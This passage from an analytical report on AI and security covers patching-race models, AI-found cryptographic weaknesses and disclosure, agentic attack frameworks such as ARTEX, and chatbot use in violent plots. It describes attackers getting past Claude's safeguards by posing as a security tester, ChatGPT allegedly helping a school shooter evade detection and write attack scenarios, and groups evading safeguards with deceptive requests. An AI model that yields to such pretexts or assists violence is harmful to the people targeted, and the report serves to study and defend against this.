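The model assumes that r stays constant and that all computers get the patch at the same time. Gradual patching changes the result only a little. If computers install the patch at a constant rate, with an average wait of three months, the chance that a given computer is still unpatched when attackers find the flaw is 11% at r = 0.5 and 33% at r = 2. An old router that never gets the patch stays exposed for as long as it is in use.

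The model also assumes that attackers are no more likely to find this flaw than any other, which is doubtful when the defender found it with AI. If a defender found the flaw with a widely available AI model, an attacker can use the same AI model to find it. Flaws that AI finds easily may therefore have a much higher r than the average flaw, and they are the ones defenders most need to fix quickly.

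#### When the patch reveals the flaw

Attackers can often locate a flaw by comparing the program before and after a patch, so the rate of discovery jumps when the patch comes out. Suppose the discovery rate r is 0.5 per year while the maker spends six and a half weeks writing the patch in secret, and that once the patch is public, attackers need another two weeks on average to work out the flaw. If a customer takes a further six and a half weeks to install the patch, there is a 96% chance that attackers will find the flaw first. Installing it within a week cuts this to 43%, and within a day to about 13%.

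Once attackers can quickly work out a flaw from its patch, automatic updates matter more than writing the patch a little sooner. A patch can even put people who don't install it at greater risk, because it reveals a flaw that attackers might otherwise have taken years to find.

#### When flaws run out

AI also helps defenders find flaws faster, but equal progress in finding flaws helps attackers unless repairs speed up too. Suppose that attackers find each flaw at a rate of 0.5 a year, that defenders find it at a rate of 2, and that a repair takes three months. Attackers find 20% of the flaws before defenders do and another 9% during repairs, so they find 29% before the flaws are fixed. If AI makes both sides four times as fast at finding flaws but repairs still take three months, that share rises to 51%.

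But the search also ends sooner. It takes nearly two years for somebody to find 99% of the flaws in a program at the original rates, but less than six months at four times the speed. If nobody adds new flaws, the program becomes much safer after a shorter but more dangerous period.

The danger continues because programmers keep adding flaws. If they add 100 a year, attackers can use 51 of each year's flaws instead of 29. Programmers can prevent this by using AI to find and remove flaws before release, while attackers don't yet have the program.

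### Whether attackers or defenders gain

Attackers are likely to gain in the near term because their work is easier to speed up than defenders' work, according to *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), a rapid expert review for the US National Academies. An attacker can use AI to find a flaw, write an exploit and compose a deceptive message in fewer steps and less time. A defender has to check alerts, coordinate several teams and change systems that other people depend on, and these tasks involve many organisations. In the race, r therefore rises quickly while T falls slowly.

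The academies compare the present with the late 1990s and early 2000s, when organisations connected their computers to the internet faster than they learned to secure them. Society depends much more on computers now, and attackers' tools are improving faster than they did then. Restricting access to the best models and limiting exports of hardware could provide more time, but the academies don't expect these measures to last, partly because open-weight models spread the same abilities.

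They are more hopeful about the long run. Many organisations now check their security only from time to time. With AI, they could continuously search for flaws, install patches and watch for intruders, using a shared, up-to-date picture of their own network. Attackers start without that picture, so defenders would have an advantage that is hard to copy.

This forecast rests mostly on reasoning about how the work is organised. The academies note that there is no widely accepted way to measure how well AI performs offensive or defensive tasks, which makes it hard to say when the balance might change.

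Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) use a different argument to reach a similar conclusion in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* They argue that when both sides invest more, this can favour attackers at low levels of investment and defenders at high levels. For example, in a ground war, a small army can't guard a long border, so as both armies grow, the invader benefits at first by sending more soldiers through the gaps. As they keep growing, the defender eventually has enough soldiers to close the gaps.

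A simplified version for software shows why. Suppose attackers and defenders each independently find a share x of all flaws, and defenders immediately fix whatever they find. Attackers can then use x(1 − x) of the flaws. If each side finds 10%, attackers can use 9%. If each finds half, attackers can use 25%. If each finds 90%, attackers can again use only 9%, because defenders have already fixed most of what attackers find.

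However, defenders don't immediately fix everything they find. If they fix only a share f, attackers can use x(1 − fx) of the flaws. This expression peaks at x = 1/(2f), which is above the maximum possible x of 1 when f is below one half. In this model, better searching by both sides therefore starts to favour defenders only if they fix more than half of what they find. The ledger's 4% is far below that, although it covers one set of reports at one point in time and should rise as maintainers work through them.

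In *‘This isn’t over’* (Nolan, 2026), Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, says that models like Mythos will eventually find all the flaws that have gone unnoticed in software for years. He expects "two years of pretty scary disclosures" while people fix them, followed by safer software.

His forecast fits the case where flaws run out. Programmers, and the AI systems that now write much of their code, keep creating new flaws, so the forecast depends on people fixing old ones faster. It also fits some software better than others. A browser that updates itself could be much safer in two years, while an industrial controller that a factory can't switch off to update, or a cheap robot whose maker has gone bankrupt, may still have every flaw it has now.

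The academies, Garfinkel and Dafoe, and Prince all allow for a dangerous period before defenders gain, so they disagree less than it might seem. The main uncertainty is how long that period will last. The 2026 counts suggest it has begun, because people are finding flaws much faster but there is little sign that repairs have sped up to match.

### Encryption, where repairs take years

When a browser connects to a bank, the two computers have to agree on a secret key over a line that anyone might be tapping. They do this with public-key cryptography, which uses calculations that are easy to do but very hard to reverse. In RSA, the best-known system, the easy calculation is multiplying two large prime numbers, and the hard one is recovering them from the product. Elliptic curve cryptography starts from a point on a curve and combines it with itself many times. Computing the result is easy,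 but working out the number of repetitions from it is hard.

The same mathematics makes digital signatures possible. A signature can prove that a software update comes from its maker, so anyone who could forge one could send malware to every computer that trusts that maker.

A weakness in this mathematics is much harder to repair than a flaw in one program, because every program that uses the system has to switch to a replacement, and the computers at both ends of a connection have to support it. Chenkai Weng, a cryptographer at Arizona State University, says in *How to Protect Yourself Online After Cloudfare's Warning Over AI Encryption* that earlier replacements took years and that nothing appears to compel companies to make this one.

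The US government had planned to change its encryption slowly. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that an executive order from June 2026 gave federal agencies until 2035 to finish. Their most important systems must change how they agree on keys by 2030 and how they sign data by 2031. If hostile researchers find a given weakness at a rate of 0.5 a year, they have an 86% chance of finding it before a four-year replacement is complete.

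For some data, even a fast replacement comes too late. The US National Security Agency (NSA) warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt once they are able to. For a message they have already copied, the relevant T is how long it has to stay secret. That might be a few months for a password, but it could be decades for a diplomatic cable or a medical record.

### Anthropic's lattice results

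Governments intended to replace RSA and elliptic curve cryptography with post-quantum cryptography, which experts designed to resist quantum computers. A large enough quantum computer could break both of the older systems, but nobody has built one. The US standards agency NIST has approved several post-quantum systems, including ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures.

ML-KEM and ML-DSA both rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. One such problem is to find the grid point nearest to a given location, which is easy in two dimensions but extremely hard in 500. Both systems use structured lattices, in which an algebraic pattern repeats. The pattern makes the systems more efficient but also gives an attacker something extra to exploit.

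On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published results that unreleased Claude models had helped it find about the mathematics of these lattices. It had shared the results two weeks earlier with several outside cryptographers, who published the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) report *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), also on 30 November. The most prominent result is a new quantum algorithm for solving certain problems on structured lattices.

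The algorithm matters because the number of steps it needs grows slowly with the size of the lattice, n. If an attack takes about 2^n steps, doubling n from 256 to 512 raises the number of steps from 2^256 to 2^512. The new algorithm is quasi-polynomial, so its number of steps grows roughly like n raised to the power log n. Ignoring constants, the same doubling would raise it only from 2^64 to 2^81. Enlarging the lattice therefore adds much less protection than cryptographers had believed.

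But the constants are so large that the algorithm is useless against today's standards. CIRG estimates that it would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations even for the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. That is far more than the best earlier attacks need, and even those are far beyond anyone's reach. The improvement also doesn't directly apply to how the standards scale, because they keep n fixed at 256 and gain strength by adding more components.

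Anthropic reported no better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. Some of its other results strengthen the theory behind unstructured lattices. Cloudflare's *Post-quantum cryptography is still safe* (2026) and Otto's *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (2026) both describe the practical risk as negligible for now.

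Cryptographers often improve on a first attack, so the results are a reason for caution. CIRG expects improvements soon but doesn't know whether they will threaten the real standards. It recommends continuing the move to post-quantum systems, using the strongest version each application can support, and designing software so that one system can quickly replace another. It also wants NIST to approve more systems that rest on different mathematics, even if they are slower.

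### The warning of 2 December

Two days later, three US agencies made a more serious announcement. The NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, together with the Office of the National Cyber Director, said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography already in use. They did not say what the discoveries were, but judged that the advances did not present an "immediate and widespread threat".

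The NSA issued a separate, more alarming announcement to operators of national security systems. It called the discoveries a significant threat to encryption, according to The Korea Herald's *US agency says recent discoveries by AI firms pose 'significant threat'* (2026), and told the operators to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately.

The two descriptions can both be true. Valsorda (2026) suggests in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that the attack may be barely practical and affordable to only a few organisations. The threat would then be real for their targets but not widespread, though it could spread if somebody made the attack cheaper.

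The same day, eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, supported the agencies in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026) and urged organisations to migrate as soon as possible. Prince, whose company also signed, wrote that people should assume the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves. Torpey (2026) reports in *Cloudflare CEO Sparks Massive Crypto Sell-Off With Encryption Warning* that Prince softened his tone within hours and advised people to follow the NSA's guidance. Bitcoin, which uses elliptic curves to authorise payments, fell by as much as 14%.

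#### Working out what is weak

Valsorda, who maintains widely used cryptographic software, tried to infer the weakness from the NSA's technical guidance. The NSA told operators to look for systems on a list that included the common 256-bit elliptic curves, and accepted larger curves and RSA as temporary substitutes. He concluded that 256-bit curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought, and that RSA might be fine for now.

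Other experts were not convinced. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi pointed out that the NSA had dropped the most common of these curves from its approved list years earlier, so the guidance might only repeat an old policy. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, though they advised businesses to migrate quickly.

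Kobeissi's objection explains the list but not everything else in the guidance. Valsorda noticed that the NSA now allowed hybrids, which it had previously recommended against. Hybrids combine an elliptic curve with a lattice system so that an attacker has to break both. He thinks the agency changed its position because hybrids are already widely available, which suggests that it was in a hurry. British officials also confirmed an undisclosed discovery but said it posed no immediate threat, according to Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*.

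On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately discovered flaws in the mathematics behind some of the internet's cryptography. The flaws don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice results. Both companies had planned to replace their own cryptography over several years and now intend to finish in the first half of 2027. Cloudflare has moved its target from 2029 to 2027.

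The most specific account so far came a few days later. *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today's Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026) summarises reporting by the *New York Times*. According to the newspaper's sources, the weakness was in elliptic curve cryptography, Anthropic had known about it since at least October, and OpenAI replicated the finding in November. These sources support Valsorda's inference, although neither company has publicly confirmed it.

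If the *Times*'s dates are right, a second group needed only a month or so to find the weakness. Calculating r from that would be a mistake, because OpenAI is one of the best-equipped laboratories in the world and may have heard that there was a weakness to find. But a hostile laboratory with similar models could now have the same hint.

#### How large the weakness might be

Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each extra bit doubles the work an attacker has to do. People have believed that a 256-bit elliptic curve provides 128 bits of security, half its length. *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific* (Cook, 2026) describes an unconfirmed rumour that the true figure is a third of the length, about 85 bits. That would make an attack nearly nine trillion times easier.

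Even so, Cook roughly estimates that the energy would cost between $10 million and $1 billion, with about $100 million as a middle figure. At the middle figure, an attack would make sense only against a target worth more than $100 million, such as a government's secrets, a very large cryptocurrency wallet or the key that signs updates for millions of computers. Ordinary people's bank connections would be safe from direct attack for now.

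That protection could disappear if somebody improves the method. Losing another ten bits of security would make an attack about 1,000 times cheaper, cutting Cook's middle figure from $100 million to about $100,000. If the rumour is true, a 384-bit curve would still provide 128 bits of security. The NSA's willingness to accept that curve as a temporary substitute is consistent with the rumour but only weak evidence for it, because the NSA had recommended the curve for years.

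### How much to disclose

The public still doesn't know how the attack works, exactly which curves it affects or what it would cost. Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted access to the findings and say they won't publish their methods or exact timelines. Cryptographers without access can't check the official assessment that there is no immediate threat. int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026) sums up the position of an outside engineer, who has only hints and second-hand reports and can't say how weak the curves are.

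Weng wants the companies and agencies to release more detail. Organisations that know which systems are at risk can replace those first. If the warning is vague, some are more likely to ignore it and others to panic. Criminals can also exploit the confusion. Ali Dehghantanha, a security researcher at the University of Guelph, told Skinner to expect fraudulent calls about an "urgent security upgrade".

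In the race model, telling people about a weakness speeds up repairs, which lowers T, but also helps attackers look in the right place, which raises r. Suppose a warning doubles r from 0.5 to 1 and cuts the replacement time from four years to one. The chance that attackers win falls from 86% to 63%, so the warning is worthwhile. If the warning cut the replacement time only to three years, the chance would rise to 95%. Publishing the full method would raise r so much that no plausible reduction in T could compensate.

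A warning without the method is therefore reasonable if organisations act on it, and its value depends on how fast they do. Anthropic, OpenAI and Cloudflare have set themselves firm deadlines, which helps, but Weng's concern about the lack of enforcement applies to everyone else.

AI companies also have to decide whether to keep searching for such weaknesses. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, recently told staff to stop using its AI on mathematics that might break cryptography, according to reporting that int08h quotes. An accidental discovery could leak, and the company might not be ready to handle it. Anthropic and OpenAI nevertheless defend testing their models' cryptographic abilities before release, because this gives defenders time to act. They cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

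CIRG asks the companies to report failed attacks as well as successful ones, including which systems resisted and how much effort each attempt took. This would be particularly useful now because a hybrid whose elliptic curve is weak gets most of its protection from the lattice system, and organisations need to know how much effort has already gone into breaking that system with AI.

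## Recorded cyberattacks using AI

In most AI-assisted attacks that investigators have described, the attackers used AI to speed up familiar methods, such as logging in with stolen passwords, and to try them against more organisations. These attacks did not depend on newly discovered flaws or broken encryption.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code to spy on about 30 organisations. The attackers got past Claude's safeguards by pretending to work for a security company that was testing clients' defences. Claude then did most of the work, from exploring networks to sorting stolen data. People chose the targets and decided whether to go ahead at a few key points, such as before Claude used stolen passwords.

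Only a few of the attempted break-ins succeeded. Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic's estimate that Claude did 80–90% of the work therefore doesn't measure how much more the group achieved by using it. If AI does 90% of the work, the same people could in principle run ten times as many attacks, but fewer if they have to spend the saved time checking for errors.

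Anthropic could describe the campaign in detail because the attackers used its service. AI companies often know less about an attack. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) found that attackers typically combine AI with ordinary tools and may use different models at different stages, so each company may have records of only part of an operation. If attackers run an open-weight model on their own computers, no AI company has records of how they used it.

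### How an attack framework works

Many of the attacks reported in autumn 2026 involved ready-made software scaffolds for hacking, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) calls agentic offensive frameworks. The operator gives the framework a target and a goal, and a language model splits the goal into steps. The framework runs ordinary hacking tools and returns the results to the model, which chooses the next step. This repeats until the attack succeeds or the operator stops it.

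To reach a company's customer records, the model might start by listing the company's public websites and sending an agent to examine each one. If an agent finds a password in a public file, the model changes its plan and has other agents try the password elsewhere. If the password doesn't work, the agents go back to examining the websites. A person could do all this too, but would probably lose patience well before checking a hundred websites.

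The best-documented framework is ARTEX. IntelFusions' *AI agent tied to China's Storm-0940 hits software vendors* (2026) explains that one agent plans, others run the tools, and all add what they find to a shared map of the target. The operator connects ARTEX to a separate language model, such as one from DeepSeek, so a better model could make the attacks more capable without any changes to ARTEX.

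In July 2026, a Chinese developer published ARTEX, an AI-driven tool for penetration testing, on the code-sharing site GitHub. The FBI has traced malicious use of the tool to at least August, according to The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026). In September, ARTEX won a contest run by the Chinese technology company Baidu. Late that month, unknown attackers used it against South Korean financial institutions and stole data, as the security company CrowdStrike reported in *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026). Attacks on Japanese companies followed in October.

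The developer withdrew the code on 8 October, but people had already made more than 12,000 copies on GitHub. The Hacker News cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the public internet between June and late November, of which 7,596 (90%) first appeared after the withdrawal. Withdrawing the code therefore failed to stop it from spreading. The count doesn't show how many attackers use ARTEX, because some panels belonged to researchers and professional testers, and news of the attacks probably drew in people who were just curious.

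### Storm-0940 and Vapor Panda

On 21 October, Microsoft blamed a break-in at ConnectWise on Storm-0940, its name for a group aligned with the Chinese state. ConnectWise makes software for managing other organisations' computers, so an attacker who gets into its systems may be able to reach many of its customers. The group's agents tried to sign in to more than 2,250 cloud tenants, which are organisations' separate areas on a shared online service. In several attacks, the group gained privileged access, with powers like an administrator's, less than three hours after first targeting the organisation.

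*Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (Greig, 2026) reports that most of the attempts failed, but that the group still gained lasting privileged access at many organisations. Even a 2% success rate (an invented figure) across 2,250 attempts would get the attackers into 45 organisations.

The three-hour figure describes only some of the attacks, so it doesn't show how long they usually took. But a company that reviews its security alerts once a day would probably notice an attack that fast too late. *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the FBI wants basic responses, such as isolating a computer or cancelling a stolen password, to happen automatically, with staff reviewing them afterwards.

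Eight days after Microsoft's announcement, CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) described another Chinese campaign, in which a group the company calls Vapor Panda had used ARTEX with DeepSeek and another commercial model. Since 17 October, the group had targeted more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries, telephone companies and American defence firms, according to The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026).

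The planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens in a single intrusion. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest cyber range, used 73 million. The two counts may not cover the same things, but a gap this large suggests real attackers are willing to use far more computing on one target than AISI's tests usually needed.

A person supervised Vapor Panda's agents and stepped in to steer them. In one case, an agent received a set of login keys that nobody had changed since 2022. The agent worked out what to do with them, but the attack also depended on somebody having obtained the keys and on the victim having failed to change them.

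According to Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike, attackers working by hand typically entered up to 40 commands an hour, but with ARTEX the rate could exceed 1,500 (Kapko, 2026, *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool*). This nearly 40-fold increase doesn't necessarily mean that attacks progress 40 times as fast, because agents try many things that a skilled person would know to skip.

It is harder to say how many of Vapor Panda's attacks succeeded. CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers went on to operate inside the networks of nine organisations, where they planted malware. It also told Kapko that about 70% of the targets, or roughly 140, had either a confirmed break-in or evidence that gave it moderate confidence in one. Both figures can be right because attackers can break in and do nothing more, or do more without leaving clear evidence. The success rate is therefore about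 4.5% by the first definition and 70% by the second, and comparing it with another campaign's rate is meaningful only if both use the same definition.

By late November, Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) named six groups that had used the framework to speed up work they already did, such as scanning networks and attacking passwords. Security companies name hacking groups differently. Vapor Panda, for example, overlaps with a group that Trend Micro calls Earth Estries, so anyone who adds up the groups in different companies' reports may count the same attackers twice.

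### What government agencies found

In early November, Richard Horne, the head of Britain's NCSC, warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents over the coming months. AI was uncovering far more software flaws than before, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

On 24 November, the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) reported that attacks using AI had risen markedly since September. This is consistent with the earlier statement, because attackers can use AI agents more without using the flaws that AI has recently found. None of the weaknesses the NCSC had seen them exploit was new. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) adds that the agents' tools offered only what a typical attacker could already get. The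 frameworks let attackers work faster, more thoroughly and at lower cost, but good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen.

The NCSC also found the attacks noisy and therefore easy to detect, though it warned that future frameworks might be stealthier. In 2018, Brundage and colleagues forecast that attacks would become harder to trace. The NCSC's observation is only weak evidence against that forecast, because investigators are more likely to know about noisy attacks than quiet ones.

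American agencies reached similar conclusions. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert from 1 December, found that the frameworks let attackers go after more organisations and try more ways into each, without changing their techniques or the flaws they target. CISA had responded to "numerous incidents" at federal agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure, but it didn't distinguish attempts from successful break-ins. *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) reports that a CISA spokesperson declined to say how many federal agencies the attacks had affected.

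On 5 December, the FBI warned that campaigns using such frameworks had been under way since at least October, against targets that included governments and police. The tools can automate the steps from the first scan to the theft of data, but people still direct the attacks. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reports that the FBI named no victims and announced no arrests. Both American agencies call the technology "super intelligence" because a presidential order requires them to use that term for AI. The term doesn't mean that the attackers have AI that surpasses humans.

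*AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (Otto, 2026) reports that Switzerland, Italy and Germany have issued similar alerts. The agencies share information and read many of the same company reports, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had worked independently. CISA's alert, for example, refers readers to the FBI, the NCSC, Google and Microsoft. However, CISA also drew on incidents it had handled itself, and the NCSC drew on reports from organisations in several sectors.

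These findings don't contradict Zero Energy, in which AI models got into a network with no planted weakness. The models that investigators have identified in real attacks, such as DeepSeek's, are weaker than the Astra models used there. Real attackers can also choose among thousands of poorly protected organisations, so they seldom need a new method. The recorded attacks therefore don't show what attackers could do with the strongest models.

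The techniques are old, but this is only partly reassuring, because AI agents could try them far more often. Suppose a small company has left a password in a public file. If attackers examine a company of that size once every 20 years, somebody will probably remove the password before anyone misuses it, but if agents check every company once a month, attackers will probably have it within weeks. The company's own security is the same in both cases, but in the first it is also protected by the effort of checking small companies, which keeps attackers from doing it often.

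### Japan's breach reports

The most useful public figures come from Japan, where businesses report leaks of personal data to a government commission whether or not AI was involved. The table takes its totals for unauthorised access from Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). Japan's fiscal year starts in April.

| Period | Reported incidents | Incidents per day |
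|---|---|---|
| Fiscal year 2025 | 1,256 | 3.4 |
| April–August 2026 | 961 | 6.3 |
| September 2026 | 303 | 10.1 |
| 1–16 October 2026 | 830 | 51.9 |

The daily rate in early October was five times September's and 15 times the previous year's. *Double Trouble* (2026), an article on the Japanese news site Nippon.com, attributes many of the attacks to AI tools. The timing is consistent with this, since attackers began using ARTEX against Japanese companies in October. However, the rate between April and August was already nearly double the previous year's. ARTEX wasn't available until July, so at least part of that earlier rise must have had another cause, possibly other AI tools or something unrelated to AI.

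The October figures also count incidents by when companies reported them, not when the attackers got in. News of the attacks may have led some companies to search their systems and find older break-ins. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) offers another possible explanation. If 100 companies pay the same firm to handle their customers' data, one break-in at that firm could lead to 100 reports, so reports can increase much faster than attacks.

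According to Xinhua, the incidents since April exposed the data of about 260 million people. This total is roughly twice Japan's population because many people were affected by more than one leak. Six incidents affected more than 10 million people each, so they account for at least 60 million of the total. A few large leaks can therefore change the total greatly even if the number of attacks stays the same. The commission's data exclude financial and telecommunications companies, both of which ARTEX users have targeted elsewhere.

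### Why the records are hard to interpret

CrowdStrike told Kapko that it had observed about 45 attacks by AI agents in September and 126 in October, with the month not quite over. The recorded number could have nearly tripled without any growth in actual attacks if CrowdStrike recognised a larger share of them in October. For example, if its customers faced 200 such attacks in each month, CrowdStrike would have recorded the same two numbers by recognising 22.5% of them in September and 63% in October.

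Detection probably did improve somewhat, because CrowdStrike published its first ARTEX report in early October and its analysts would have known better what to look for afterwards. Better detection probably doesn't explain the whole increase, since the NCSC also noticed a rise and Japan's totals don't depend on anyone recognising AI. But CrowdStrike's counts don't show how much of the growth was real.

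Investigators usually have to infer the use of AI from traces. According to Constantin, the FBI's list of signs includes sudden bursts of traffic, several new accounts created within seconds, and the word "artex" in file names or in the labels that programs send to a server. Ordinary automated tools can also produce bursts of traffic, so investigators may wrongly conclude that an attacker used AI. They may also fail to detect AI, because attackers can change the labels. Careful attackers are more likely to do this, so the records probably overrepresent clumsy attacks.

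The evidence in the Vapor Panda case is unusually strong because investigators recovered transcripts of what the agents did, but the public knows about the case mainly through CrowdStrike. CrowdStrike and Microsoft both sell security products, so they benefit when customers take such attacks seriously. Anthropic and OpenAI report on the misuse of their own models, which gives them a reason to emphasise how well they detect it. These companies hold evidence that nobody else has, so it would be better to let independent investigators check their records than to ignore their reports.

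Many attacks go unrecorded. Some victims don't notice a break-in and others keep it quiet, while failed attempts are so common that few organisations report them. Storm-0940's 2,250 attempted sign-ins are an exception, and Microsoft could count them because it runs the service involved. Without the number of attempts, researchers can't tell whether AI makes each attack more likely to succeed or only lets attackers try more often.

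People can also blame attackers for events they didn't cause. Skinner notes that American officials attributed most of a recent series of computer outages to technical faults, although the Department of Agriculture reported a security incident. Political tension, new reporting rules or a flaw in a popular product could also raise the number of recorded incidents even if attackers' use of AI hasn't changed.

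### How to tell whether AI has raised total harm

A rise in AI-assisted attacks doesn't necessarily mean more harm, because attackers may use AI for attacks they would otherwise have carried out by hand. Suppose attackers carry out 1,000 damaging break-ins one year, all by hand, and the next year carry out 600 with AI and 400 without. AI-assisted attacks rose from zero to 600, but the total didn't change.

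Better evidence would come from following the same organisations for several years and recording all their losses from attacks. Insurers could do this for their regular customers, recording measures such as money lost and days of disruption. Independent investigators could then look for signs of AI in a random sample of the break-ins, using the same method each year so that better detection isn't mistaken for growth in the use of AI.

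The researchers would need to report the typical loss as well as the total, since one huge theft, such as the October theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, can outweigh thousands of ordinary ones. They could also set up decoy computers that record every attempted attack, including failures. If the decoys stayed the same from year to year, a rise in attempts would be easier to interpret than a rise in reported incidents.

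Researchers could separate AI from other causes by comparing organisations that have the weaknesses AI agents look for with organisations that don't. In a hypothetical example, yearly break-ins rise from 20 to 60 per 1,000 companies among those with exposed passwords, but only from 10 to 12 among the rest. A cause that affected every company equally, such as a new reporting rule, couldn't easily explain the difference. Ordinary password-guessing software might explain it, so the researchers would still need investigators' evidence that AI was involved.

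Losses could also be compared between countries as the frameworks spread. ARTEX attacks became known in South Korea in late September and in Japan in October. If losses rose in each country soon after the attacks began there, but stayed level in similar countries the attackers hadn't yet reached, AI would be a much more likely cause. Japan already collects some of the necessary data. Its commission could make the data more useful by asking every company how and when the attackers got in, and whether investigators found signs of an AI framework.

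## Recorded physical attacks and sabotage

In most publicly recorded physical attacks involving AI, people asked a chatbot for help and then carried out the violence themselves. Hackers have also used AI against the computers that control machinery, and armies have used drones that choose their own targets. An attack can involve AI without depending on it, so it matters which step the AI did and whether the attacker could easily have done it another way.

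### Attackers who consulted chatbots

On New Year's Day 2025, a Tesla Cybertruck exploded outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas. Matthew Livelsberger, the US Army Special Forces soldier who had rented the truck, fatally shot himself. According to CBS News' *Tesla Cybertruck bomber used ChatGPT to plan Las Vegas attack, police say*, he had asked ChatGPT about explosives, where to buy materials and how to get a phone anonymously. The sheriff called this a "game changer" and knew of no earlier case in the United States of ChatGPT helping someone build a device.

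OpenAI said ChatGPT had given Livelsberger publicly available information, along with warnings. As a Special Forces soldier, he may already have known some of it. When the police announced their findings, they hadn't determined what set off the explosion, so it was unclear whether the chatbot's answers had affected it. The FBI concluded that the bombing was probably a suicide and that Livelsberger probably had post-traumatic stress disorder. The evidence shows that he used ChatGPT to plan the bombing, but it gives no reason to think he would have failed or given up without it.

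*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a brief from the American think tank CSIS, describes a similar case in India, citing a charge sheet from May 2026. The charge sheet reportedly accuses the main suspect in a November 2025 bombing in Delhi of using both YouTube and ChatGPT to learn how to make an explosive device. If YouTube taught much of the same material, ChatGPT may have added little, although a chatbot, unlike a video, can answer follow-up questions.

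Of these cases, the school shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026 has the most detailed account of the conversations. ABC News' *ChatGPT helped school shooter avoid detection as she plotted mass killing* (2026) reports that a court filing from December quotes chat logs in which ChatGPT helped the teenage attacker avoid detection. CBS News' *How ChatGPT helped fuel the Tumbler Ridge shooter's violent fantasies* reports that, according to the lawsuit, the chatbot also helped with making a weapon part and wrote elaborate shooting scenarios. These are allegations, and the plaintiffs chose which parts of the logs to quote.

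A search engine can supply facts, but it doesn't write scenarios around one person's fantasies, so OpenAI's usual reply that the information was available elsewhere is only a partial answer. If the logs are accurate, the chatbot's influence on the attacker's motivation may have mattered as much as anything it taught her. That influence is even harder to measure than technical help, because nobody can observe what she would have done without the chatbot.

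The filing also alleges that OpenAI had internal warnings about the attacker and didn't alert the authorities (McQue, 2026, *How ChatGPT helped Canadian school shooter plan an attack and avoid detection*). Florida's attorney general has been investigating the company over a separate deadly shooting at Florida State University. The suspect in that shooting allegedly discussed his plans with ChatGPT beforehand, according to an article on the US House Homeland Security Committee's website.

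In October 2026, the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism in The Hague published *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*. The paper identifies at least eleven extremist plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI, and analyses twelve. A few months earlier, police in Montreal arrested a teenager on suspicion of planning a school attack, allegedly with help from AI.

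*AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025* (Broekaert and Webber, 2025) describes a significant rise in plots involving AI that year. As with cyberattacks, this doesn't necessarily mean there were more plots in total. Chatbots were becoming more popular generally, so more plotters would have used them even if AI had no effect on violence.

In tests, chatbots have often given information that could help someone plan an attack. The monitoring group Tech Against Terrorism sent 27 models more than 2,300 requests based on real terrorist uses, and 32% of the requests produced usable information, according to the German broadcaster DW. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, a covert test by the US government's audit office, found that common AI platforms could produce viable attack plans. These tests measure what a plotter can get from a chatbot, which is only part of uplift, the extra ability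 AI gives someone to carry out an attack.

### An armed group that adopted AI

The best evidence of an organisation using AI to support attacks comes from Nigeria. Antonia Juelich interviewed 27 former members of the jihadist group Boko Haram for a study that the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy published in 2026. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that she held 57 face-to-face interviews and found that both of the group's main factions used AI for weapons, tactics, secrecy and reviewing past missions. They used most of the well-known chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, and got around the safeguards with deceptive requests and multiple accounts.

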